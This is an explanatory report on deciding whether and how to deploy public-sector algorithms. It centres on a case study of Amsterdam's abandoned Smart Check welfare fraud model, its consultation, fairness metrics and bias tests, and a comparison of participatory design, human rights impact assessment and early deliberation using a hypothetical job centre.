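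### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with controlling any technology. Early on, people can easily change the technology but do not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they do know, it is so established that change is slow and expensive.

The first half of the dilemma seems to favour deliberation before design. Before an agency signs a contract, it can still choose more caseworkers over software. Kawakami and colleagues point out that teams become reluctant to consider alternatives once they have invested in an idea. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that early public feedback can save time and money later. This is plausible, but the handbook gives no evidence for it and includes it in a list of talking points for persuading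 an agency's leaders.

However, people consulted this early have to guess what effects a system will have. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) notes that the effects of AI systems are hard to predict, and gives the example of tools that raise productivity now but may leave people less skilled in the long run. Discussion can also stay abstract. Everybody in the benefits office may agree that the software should be "fair" and only discover later, from real cases, that they meant different things.

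The conclusions of early deliberation also seldom bind anyone. US agencies have no general duty to document early deliberation, and Kawakami and colleagues think that outside pressure may be necessary to make them do it properly. In five cases in Chappidi and Singh's survey, the organisation went ahead with a system that the practitioner thought it should have dropped. One practitioner warned a client that software for extracting details from leases might invent information, but the client wanted AI first.

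The usual reply to Collingridge is to deliberate more than once. In Vallor's example, a company that makes health devices looks for ethical risks at four fixed points: when it first proposes a device, when it has a prototype, when early users test it and after launch. Each time, the team assumes that it missed something before. Mushkani similarly wants cities to "re-commission" AI systems periodically, so that a system needs fresh approval to continue. If later reviews are planned, participants can use the first meeting to settle questions they can already answer, such as whether the purpose is acceptable, and discuss error rates once they have been measured.

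Repeating the discussion does not remove the dilemma, because the organisation has spent more money by each later meeting. Amsterdam, for instance, discussed whether to build its welfare system only late in the project. One remedy is to agree at the first meeting, when nobody yet has much to lose, on the conditions for stopping the project. The benefits office might decide to test the fraud detector on old cases and drop it if fewer than one in three of the people it flags had committed fraud.

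Collingridge advised choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse. The benefits office could sign a one-year contract, keep the caseworkers who do the checks by hand, and let somebody outside the project team decide whether to stop.

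## What did consultation and assessment achieve in Amsterdam's welfare project?

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that selected welfare applications for investigation, and abandoned it in November 2023. During the project, the city consulted benefit recipients, assessed the system's effects on human rights and tested it for bias. It also let journalists examine the results, which is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves once staff are using it.

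Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is based on interviews with the officials and their critics. The statistics behind it come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), published on the website Open Research Amsterdam, gives the city's version.

### What the city wanted

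When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late while they investigate. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

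The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators, increase the share of investigations that ended in rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The developers knew about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Amsterdam had a poor record of its own. It had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, and until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home. Compared with these practices, a system that left most applicants alone could reasonably look like progress.

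Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

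The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who runs a university AI laboratory that the city consulted, points out that old prejudices can pass into a new system this way. If staff had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to treat that group as more likely to cheat. The city also admitted that its labels for these cases were open to subjective interpretation.

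### The approvals and the advice to stop

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also carried out several formal assessments, including a data protection impact assessment and IAMA, the Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. It lists them in the national Algorithm Register, under the machine-translated title *Researchworthiness*.

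The register entry links to the data protection assessment but names the human rights assessment without linking to it. It mentions that the assessments identified the remaining risks but does not list them. Readers of the entry therefore cannot tell how officials answered IAMA's questions (such as whether a less intrusive method would work) or whether the answers changed anything.

The Participation Council, an official advisory body, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and met with it twice more, but the members remained opposed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It called the use of age as a risk factor discriminatory and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the system disproportionate,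 because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city's own figures roughly support the 3%. Caseworkers flagged around 7% of people, and more than half of the investigations found nothing, so investigators found something wrong in about 3% of cases. For every 1,000 applicants, Smart Check would therefore profile about 970 who had done nothing wrong.

The city also used the word "proportionality", but for a different comparison. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the model would be proportionate because it would cause fewer unnecessary investigations than caseworkers did. Staff already read every application. But the Participation Council was asking whether catching a few more incorrect applications could justify profiling everyone, and a more accurate model would not have settled that.

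The city reduced the number of variables and dropped age from the model, but it did not stop the project. This was consultation in the terms used earlier. The Participation Council then withdrew.

Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thinks the group was too emotional about the benefits system and too afraid of another scandal. But the objections were quite specific. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients at a local welfare union, similarly worried that officials could use the system to avoid responsibility and that its mistakes would be harder to correct. If de Koning is right that no version would have satisfied the council, that was a reason to decide whether to build the system before spending money on it.

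Elected politicians had even less influence at this stage. City council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them.

### What the first bias test measured

The city's data team ran its first full bias test in May 2022. That month it also published a guide to bias, *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), which warns that bias often arises when a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use nationality but was still biased against people without Dutch nationality, because other inputs can be related to nationality.

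For this test, the team ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and used them to calculate four measures of fairness.

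| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | People flagged, out of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |

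The false positive share is the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate:

- Non-Dutch: 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%
- Dutch: 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.70%, allowing for rounding

The model's flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. But it flagged so many more non-Dutch applicants that a larger share of them faced a needless investigation. The model was unfair to Dutch applicants by the second measure and to non-Dutch applicants by the other three.

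The city chose to equalise the false positive share because an investigation without cause can be frightening, and officials wanted every group to bear that burden equally. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The city's choice is defensible, but it is a value judgement, and neither the Participation Council nor the elected council seems to have made it.

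The last two rows also reveal how the groups differed. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that needed no investigation:

- Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40.3%
- Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53.0%

Investigators judged that 59.7% of the non-Dutch group and 47.0% of the Dutch group in this data merited investigation. When these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot produce equal results for both groups on all four measures.

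If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 15 ÷ 40.3 = 37% for non-Dutch people and 15 ÷ 53.0 = 28% for Dutch people. A non-Dutch applicant with a flawless application would still have been more likely to be wrongly flagged than a Dutch applicant with one. If the city had instead set the false positive rate at 30% for both groups, it would have wrongly flagged 12% of the non-Dutch group and 16% of the Dutch group.

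A more accurate model could narrow several gaps between the two groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, with any reduction in bias on one measure always increasing it on another. But a model could not close every gap unless it made no mistakes, and even then it would flag the two groups at different rates.

The 59.7% and 47.0% are not rates of fraud among Amsterdam's applicants. They are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged and much closer to the share of training cases labelled "investigation worthy", which was over half. They also depend on the investigators' judgement. If investigators were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, the groups would appear to differ even with the same number of mistakes in their forms.

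### Correcting the data, and de Zwart's objections

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so they reweighted the training data. Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others during training. The invented example below has 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 50 | 1.10 | 55 |
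| Western, did not | 50 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 60 | 0.92 | 55 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.13 | 45 |

In the unweighted data, non-Western applicants were more likely than other applicants to have merited investigation. After weighting, the rate is 55% in both groups, so characteristics common among non-Western applicants should raise the model's scores less.

The reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew considerably. The bias against men, which the team had not tried to correct, remained. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the reweighting made this worse. The city did not notice because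 its bias analysis did not cover parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally on its AI systems, saw the plan in February 2023. In a letter to officials, he argued that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. A model could, for instance, wrongly flag 20% of Dutch men and 20% of non-Dutch women, but only 10% of Dutch women and 10% of non-Dutch men. If the four groups were the same size, a test by nationality would show 15% for both Dutch and non-Dutch people, and a test by gender would show 15% for both men and women. Neither test would reveal that non-Dutch women were wrongly flagged twice as often as non-Dutch men.

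The city could also have tested combinations of characteristics. But each extra division makes the groups smaller and the results less reliable, so de Zwart was right that such biases would be hard to detect.

His more basic objection was that using data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do may not be legitimate. Smart Check estimated whether an application already contained errors, so it did not exactly predict the future. But it put people under suspicion because they resembled others whom the city had investigated, and no bias test can show whether that is acceptable. Caseworkers who rely on experience do something similar, though less systematically.

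De Zwart thought the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Amnesty International takes a similar view. It wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms and wants public bodies to stop using them now, as van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that checks such systems for ministries, would by contrast allow profiling of welfare recipients under tightly defined conditions if the system avoids protected characteristics such as gender.

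### The pilot and the two accounts of it

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The earlier tests had not affected anybody, but this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch people. In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the reweighted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women and also more likely to wrongly flag people with Dutch nationality. The accounts from Lighthouse Reports and the city's project page differ on much of the rest.

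| | Lighthouse Reports | Open Research Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to August 2023 | April to August 2023 |
| Performance | More investigations, with about the same chance of finding a problem as before | Appeared to be better than the old method |
| People wrongly flagged | Too many | Fewer than before |
| Bias | Against women and Dutch nationals, among others | Inconclusive |

The Algorithm Register gives a third set of dates for the pilot, from April to July. The city may have started with a limited number of applications in the spring and used the model on all of them from June. That would fit both accounts, although neither describes the pilot this way.

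The disagreement about performance is more serious. If the model flagged more people and was right about as often, it must have wrongly flagged more of them. But the city had aimed to reduce the proportion of false positives, which can fall slightly even when their number rises. For example, if caseworkers flag 100 people and are wrong about 55, their error rate is 55%. If the model flags 130 and is wrong about 69, its error rate is 53%, but it sends 14 more people to a needless investigation. This might explain how both sides reached their conclusions, although Open Research Amsterdam states that the number of false positives also fell.

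City officials completed a final evaluation at the end of 2023 and presented it to a city council committee, apparently in February 2024 (the project page gives the year as 2023, which must be a mistake). The evaluation should resolve the question, but the project page summarises its results in two sentences and gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports has published its data and code, so its account is easier to check than the city's.

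The journalists' testing was not fully independent of the city. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests and city staff ran them and returned the totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse Reports knows of. The staff could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

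The two conclusions about bias may be compatible. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size could easily show a worrying gap without establishing its cause, and de Koning's explanation was that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

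Lighthouse Reports can explain part of the poor performance. Over half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and a higher threshold would not necessarily have removed it.

Even the comparison with caseworkers is uncertain. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same application alongside the algorithm, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's register entry suggests a possible reason for the confusion. An enforcement employee checked each application that the model flagged, and a different employee made the final decision, but nobody seems to have screened all the applications without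 the model to show what caseworkers would have done on their own.

### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended that the city end its use of Smart Check. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. Members of the project team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

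The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The true figure is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work. If the projected savings of €2.4 million a year had been realistic, the project would have paid for itself within three months, so the cost alone was not a strong argument against trying it. But IJmker recalls talking with a colleague about hiring people to contact residents in person instead.

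Open Research Amsterdam's claim that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the algorithm's development is fair for the choice of variables, since the Participation Council objected to the use of age and the city removed it. But the council mainly advised the city to stop, and the city continued for another 20 months. When it stopped, it cited the uncertainty about discrimination that remained after the pilot. The politicians may have remembered the council's warning by then, but there is no evidence that the warning alone would have persuaded them to stop.

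The Participation Council could challenge the system's purpose in March 2022 without test results. Its members expected discrimination but could not measure it or know which groups it would affect. The bias tests measured it and led to a correction, but they did not address whether the city should profile applicants or predict what happened after the correction. The city could find that out only by using the model on people its mistakes could harm.

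If the city had followed the council's advice, Smart Check would not have led to any needless investigations. But the city would also have missed what the later tests showed about its own caseworkers.

The Participation Council no longer exists. The city's executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after Groot Wassink's announcement, and the city council agreed, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The timing does not show that the two decisions were connected.

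Elected officials have gained some control over such systems, at least formally. In October 2023 the city's audit office recommended that the executive decide whether an algorithm is fair, and that it discuss with the city council how certain they should be that a system is free of bias. The executive accepted this in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. Smart Check's fairness measure was chosen long before the city council heard of the project.

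### Were the caseworkers any better?

While developing the Smart Check model, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city cancelled Smart Check, it went back to having caseworkers decide whom to flag.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds this difficult to accept. He argues that many of de Zwart's concerns about layered biases also apply to caseworkers, and describes the cancellation as "a decision to go back to the analog process". Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The executive had similarly written to the audit office that human bias is at least as hard to detect as an algorithm's, and that a well-designed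 algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker.

Berkers is right that cancelling the model did not end discrimination in Amsterdam's welfare office, but his argument gives the city little reason to have kept it. In the pilot, Smart Check wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the caseworkers had, and according to the journalists it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Another year of work might have improved it, but the earlier correction had also looked successful until the city used the model on real applicants.

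Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, accepts that the old process discriminates and says the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates did not want to choose between a biased algorithm and biased caseworkers. They wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, recipients' duty to document every change in their lives, and officials' distrust of claimants.

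The finding about caseworkers also needs some caution, because a flag counted as wrong only if investigators found nothing. If investigators were stricter with non-Dutch people, they would have confirmed more of the flags against them, and the screening would have looked biased against Dutch applicants. There is no direct evidence that this happened in Amsterdam. But an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, as Gore-Langton reported in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (2026).

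Amsterdam could examine this by having two investigators separately assess a random sample of applications without seeing the applicants' names or nationalities. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

Bodaar says that the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart has suggested using AI instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system would also need personal data and make mistakes, but a person it wrongly picked out might only receive an unnecessary letter.

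## What can each tool establish, and what needs other evidence?

Suppose a job centre has 2,000 unemployed clients, 400 of them refugees, and 200 places a year on a paid training course. Staff currently choose who gets a place. The centre wants software that ranks clients by how much the course would help them. Claims about this software could range from "it might overlook refugees" to "it breaks the law", and each needs its own kind of evidence.

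### Seven claims about a system

| Claim | What the three methods can contribute | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A harm is possible | Any of them can give a plausible account of how it would come about | A technical description of the system |
| It has happened | Participatory design and HRIA, through interviews; deliberation before design, only for similar systems elsewhere | Case files or logs that confirm the account |
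| It is common | HRIA, if it includes statistics | A bias test, or a survey of randomly chosen people |
| The system caused it | Interviews can suggest how | A field trial, or a rerun of the software on corrected data |
| It is unlawful | HRIA can apply the legal tests | A ruling by a court or regulator |
| The system is worse than what it replaces | Deliberation before design can list the alternatives | A test of both on the same cases |
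| Affected people accept it | Participatory design and deliberation can record what participants think and why | A vote or representative survey, and a real chance to refuse |

A single client can establish that a harm has happened. If a refugee explains that the centre never recorded her nursing certificate because its form accepts only domestic ones, her file can confirm it. But her case does not show how many of the other 399 refugees have the same problem.

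Causes are harder to establish. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) points out that impact assessments rely on qualitative or observational data about long, complex processes, which rarely provide causal evidence. Suppose refugees used to get 40 of the 200 places but get only 24 in the software's first year. In the same year, the centre moved the course to a site with poor bus connections, and few refugees own cars. To find out whether the software or the move caused the drop, the centre could randomly choose which of its branches use the software. If refugees' share of places falls just as far in the branches without it, the move is the likelier cause. To find out why one client missed out, the centre can add the missing certificate to her file and run the software again. If she rises from 600th to 90th, the missing certificate kept her off the course.

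Field trials can also miss harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) explains that medical trials are unlikely to reveal harms that are new, rare or slow to appear, and that many exclude the patients most at risk. A job centre would make the same mistake if it excluded clients who need interpreters from its trial.

Human rights lawyers often use a three-part test to judge whether an interference with a right is lawful. They ask whether a measure interferes with a right, whether a law permits the interference, and whether it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, by Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, proposes adapting this test for AI. Assessors, rather than a bias test, have to answer these questions, and if a court disagrees with their answers, the job centre must follow the court.

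An HRIA measures a system against rights, so it also does not reliably show whether the software is worse than the staff. The centre could compare their error rates by testing both on the same 2,000 files. Somebody would still have to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, such as staff favouring clients they like and software reading clients' health records. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) says it is unclear what unit severity should be measured in, and that the European Commission thought impacts on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

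### Do predicted impacts come true?

Before a system exists, assessors have to predict its impacts. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), drawing on earlier research, describes this as partly a thought experiment, in which assessors can overlook or underestimate impacts they fail to imagine. The best evidence on how often such predictions prove accurate comes from outside AI.

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) compared 865 predictions about 28 UK projects with what happened. Only 488 could be checked, mainly because the others were vague or data was missing. Of the 488, 383 were accurate or nearly so, which is a good record for the checkable predictions but only 44% of the total. The audit found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. Assessors of AI may do worse because some harms, such as a refugee never hearing about a course, are harder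 to notice than a polluted river.

*Predicted and observed impacts of COVID-19 lockdowns* (Green, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) compared the predictions of two health impact assessments from spring 2020 with the impacts later observed. The Scottish team took one week and consulted no stakeholders, while the Welsh team took about six weeks and interviewed 15. Nearly all the impacts occurred in the direction the teams predicted, including loss of income and more domestic abuse. One exception was older people's mental health, which both teams expected to suffer most, but older people reported less anxiety and loneliness than younger people.

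Green and colleagues evaluated their own work and did not test the predictions of severity. Predicting the direction of an effect is also fairly easy, since "Refugees will get fewer places" is correct whether they lose one place or thirty. Undocumented migrants were the only group for which they had no data, and the Scottish team had predicted that this group might be reluctant to use health services. People whom an assessment is likely to miss may also be missing from the records needed to confirm its predictions.

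Green and colleagues knew of no other study that had checked a health impact assessment in this way. Such checks are difficult partly because a successful assessment can make its predictions look wrong. If assessors warn the job centre about foreign certificates and staff then record them by hand, the predicted gap never appears.

There is even less evidence on whether human rights impact assessments work. *Human rights impact assessment of business activities*, published about a decade ago, says its author knew of no study that had systematically evaluated their effectiveness for particular sites or projects. ECNL advises public institutions to check later whether the predicted impacts occurred and to publish updated assessments, which would gradually supply some of this evidence.

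More research has examined whether assessments influence decisions. *Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments* (Dannenberg, 2016) reviewed five evaluations covering about 200 assessments and found that the assessments had directly influenced some decisions and given community members a stronger voice. This doesn't show that their predictions were accurate, because a mistaken prediction can also influence a decision.

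Assessors also tend to find the harms their form covers. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes an 80-minute exercise in which 38 students worked in small teams on an imagined video chatbot, using one of three templates: Microsoft's, the Canadian government's or one from a US government council. Afterwards, half the students chose a different value as the most urgent one to address. All five students who newly listed stereotyping as a top concern had used Microsoft's template, which covers it. Only the US template covered children, and several students who used it became concerned about them. No group worked without a template, so some of the changes may have come from the discussion itself, but that would not explain why the new concerns matched the templates. If a report does not mention a harm, readers should therefore check whether the form covered it.

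The results may also depend on who completes the form. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) describes a toolkit for assessing large online platforms. In a simulated test, a persona representing a platform's compliance team played down infringements of every right except freedom of expression and information. This is not evidence about real compliance teams. To get that evidence, a regulator could give real teams and outside assessors the same case and compare their ratings.

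### The chance of missing a harm

Interviewers can miss a harm simply because they didn't meet anybody who would mention it. Let p be the share of affected people who would report the harm if asked, and suppose the organisers choose n people at random. Each person fails to report it with probability 1 − p, so all n fail to report it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person reports it is

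1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share who would report the harm | 12 people | 60 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 11% | 45% | 95% |

With 12 participants, the job centre would probably miss a harm that 5% of its clients would report. With 60, it would almost certainly hear about that harm but would probably miss one that 1% would report, even though 1% is 20 clients. Organisers who want a second account, in case the first is mistaken, need more people. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) cites a calculation that it takes 29 people for an 80% chance of hearing twice about something that 10% would mention.

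The share of clients who would report a harm, p, depends on trust as well as on how many people suffer it. Suppose missing certificates have harmed 200 of the 2,000 clients, or 10%. If half of them would report it, p is 5%. If most are afraid of losing their benefits and only one in ten would report it, p is 1%, and even 60 interviews would probably fail to reveal the harm.

Silence is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Missing data as data* explains the "rule of three": if none of n people reports something, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. If 60 randomly chosen clients report no problem, up to 5% of all clients, or 100 people, might still report one. The number harmed could be even higher, because the rule doesn't account for people who would keep quiet. Silence is more informative if nearly everybody has answered truthfully, but few organisers achieve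 this.

Researchers who use interviews often stop much earlier. Guest and colleagues describe a study of 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa, in which the first 12 produced 92% of the 114 themes. This doesn't contradict the table, because the 114 themes are only those that came up in the 60 interviews, and a problem nobody mentioned isn't in the total.

The formula also assumes random selection, but most interviewers choose people for what they are likely to know. Choosing this way can make a harm much easier to find. If a refugee advice centre refers clients who have complained about the course, and half of them would mention the certificate problem, an interviewer has an 88% chance of hearing about it in three interviews.

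Recruitment can also make a harm impossible to find. If caseworkers invite the clients they see most often, and everyone with a missing certificate has stopped coming, none of those invited will have experienced the harm, and interviewing more of them won't reveal it. Participants who know each other may add less information than their number suggests, since ten people from one church may all have had the same helpful caseworker.

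Asking people directly usually reveals more than waiting for them to complain. Loke and colleagues report that medical researchers record substantially more side effects when they actively look for them or use checklists. A survey of Muslims by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that only 6% of victims of discrimination had reported it or complained in the year before the survey. Most did not report it because they did not think anything would change. If the job centre's clients complained at the same rate, six complaints would mean about 100 victims.

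Interviews and statistics are most useful together. The job centre could interview a dozen refugees referred by the advice centre, learn about the certificates, and then count how many clients lack one and where those clients rank. If the figures also show that clients over 55 rank unexpectedly low, it could interview some of them next. The two kinds of evidence may still disagree. If refugees report discrimination but a bias test shows no gap, the test may have grouped them with other migrants who do well, or the refugees may have mistaken a shortage of places for bias. The job centre would need to investigate both.

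### Harms people cannot see, and harms they accept

Interviews can't reveal a harm that its victims don't know about. If the job centre writes only to the 200 clients at the top of the list, the others may never learn that there was a course. Those who do hear of it know only their own result. If refugees get 24 places and other clients get 176, 94% of refugees miss out, but so do 89% of the others. A refugee who misses out can't tell from that result alone that refugees were less likely to get a place.

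If both groups had the same success rate, refugees would have got 40 places. The ranking may therefore have denied 16 refugees a place, but the success rates aren't enough to identify them, and none of them has an obvious reason to complain. A bias test can detect the gap in success rates if the centre records who is a refugee. Refugees couldn't have reported this harm themselves, but the centre could then show them the figures in a workshop and ask what might explain the gap.

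People may also accept a system that violates their rights. In its advice on AI tools for public consultations, ECNL says that an HRIA "is not user testing". A client may find the software quick and easy to use without knowing who else can read her file. Another client may agree to everything because the job centre can stop his benefits.

A majority cannot give up a minority's rights. If all 400 refugees voted against the software and all 1,600 other clients voted for it, it would have 80% support, but the refugees' claim of discrimination would be just as strong. Conversely, a client may dislike a ranking that respects all her rights.

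### The three methods compared

| | Participatory design | HRIA | Deliberation before design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What do affected people know and want, and how should the system reflect it? | Which rights are at risk, how severely, and what would prevent or repair the damage? | Should the system exist, for what purpose and within what limits? |
| Timing | Usually once a project is under way | Ideally before development, then repeated | Before anyone specifies the system |
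| Participants | Designers with users and other affected people | Assessors with affected people and experts | Experts, staff, citizens or affected people |
| Standard of judgement | Participants' needs and values | Internationally recognised human rights | Reasons that participants can defend to each other |
| Output | Requirements, prototypes and changes | A list of impacts by severity, with measures against them | A recommendation to build, change or refuse |
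| Power to stop a project | Only if participants have bargaining power or the organiser grants it | Usually advisory, unless law or policy makes it binding | Usually advisory, but easiest to follow because little money is at stake |
| Typical failure | Consultation without influence | Paperwork that justifies an earlier decision | Abstract discussion of a choice that managers have already made |

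Organisations often don't define who can stop a project. Skoric and colleagues interviewed 15 people who were developing or assessing AI in Dutch public institutions. In most of the projects, it was not always clear who could decide whether a system went ahead, or on what basis. ECNL recommends getting senior managers to agree in advance to act on an HRIA, even if that means stopping development. It also suggests letting civil society organisations veto features that pose human rights risks, which would give them more power than participants had in nearly all the projects described so far.

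### One proposal, three verdicts

Suppose the job centre uses all three methods before it buys the software.

Staff, clients and local residents deliberate first. They point out that a ranking cannot create more places. If 800 clients would benefit from the course, 600 of them will miss out however accurate the software is. The group recommends that the centre ask for money for more places and, until it gets that money, draw lots among the clients who would benefit.

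The centre then holds design workshops with 15 clients. They want the software because they think staff choose their favourites. They also want it to read their health records, so that they don't have to explain an illness to every new caseworker.

Finally, human rights assessors apply the three-part test to the health records. Reading the records of 2,000 people interferes with their privacy. A law permits it in this example, but the assessors think the centre could rank clients almost as well by asking them on a form about health problems that affect their work. They conclude that reading everybody's records would be disproportionate.

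Each of the three groups answered a different question, so the centre shouldn't settle this by counting how many support the software. The workshops showed that clients find it a burden to keep explaining their illnesses, and the assessors should take that into account. But 15 clients cannot consent for the other 1,985. As a compromise, the centre could let each client choose between sharing their records and filling in the form. The choice is free only if it doesn't affect a client's chance of a place. The centre could check this by ranking volunteers once from their records and once from the form.

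Other assessors might reach a different conclusion about the records. Dutch teams piloting IAMA, the human rights assessment for algorithms, struggled with this kind of trade-off, in which an alternative is slightly less effective but intrudes less on people's rights. It would help to know how many clients with serious illnesses the form misses. The case for using the records would be much stronger if the form missed half of them than if it missed one in fifty.

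The disagreement over whether to draw lots or rank by need is mostly about fairness, and both methods may be lawful. Drawing lots would also prevent favouritism, so the centre should ask the clients what they think of it before assuming they insist on software. If they still prefer a ranking, an elected council has a better claim to decide than the assessors or a workshop of 15 people.

The methods can also conflict when assessors approve a system that affected people reject. In Amsterdam, several bodies approved the welfare algorithm, but the Participation Council wanted the city to stop. A favourable assessment removes one objection to a system but is not a reason to build it. If the job centre decides against the software, it should still find out whether its staff choose their favourites, because the clients complained about the existing process.
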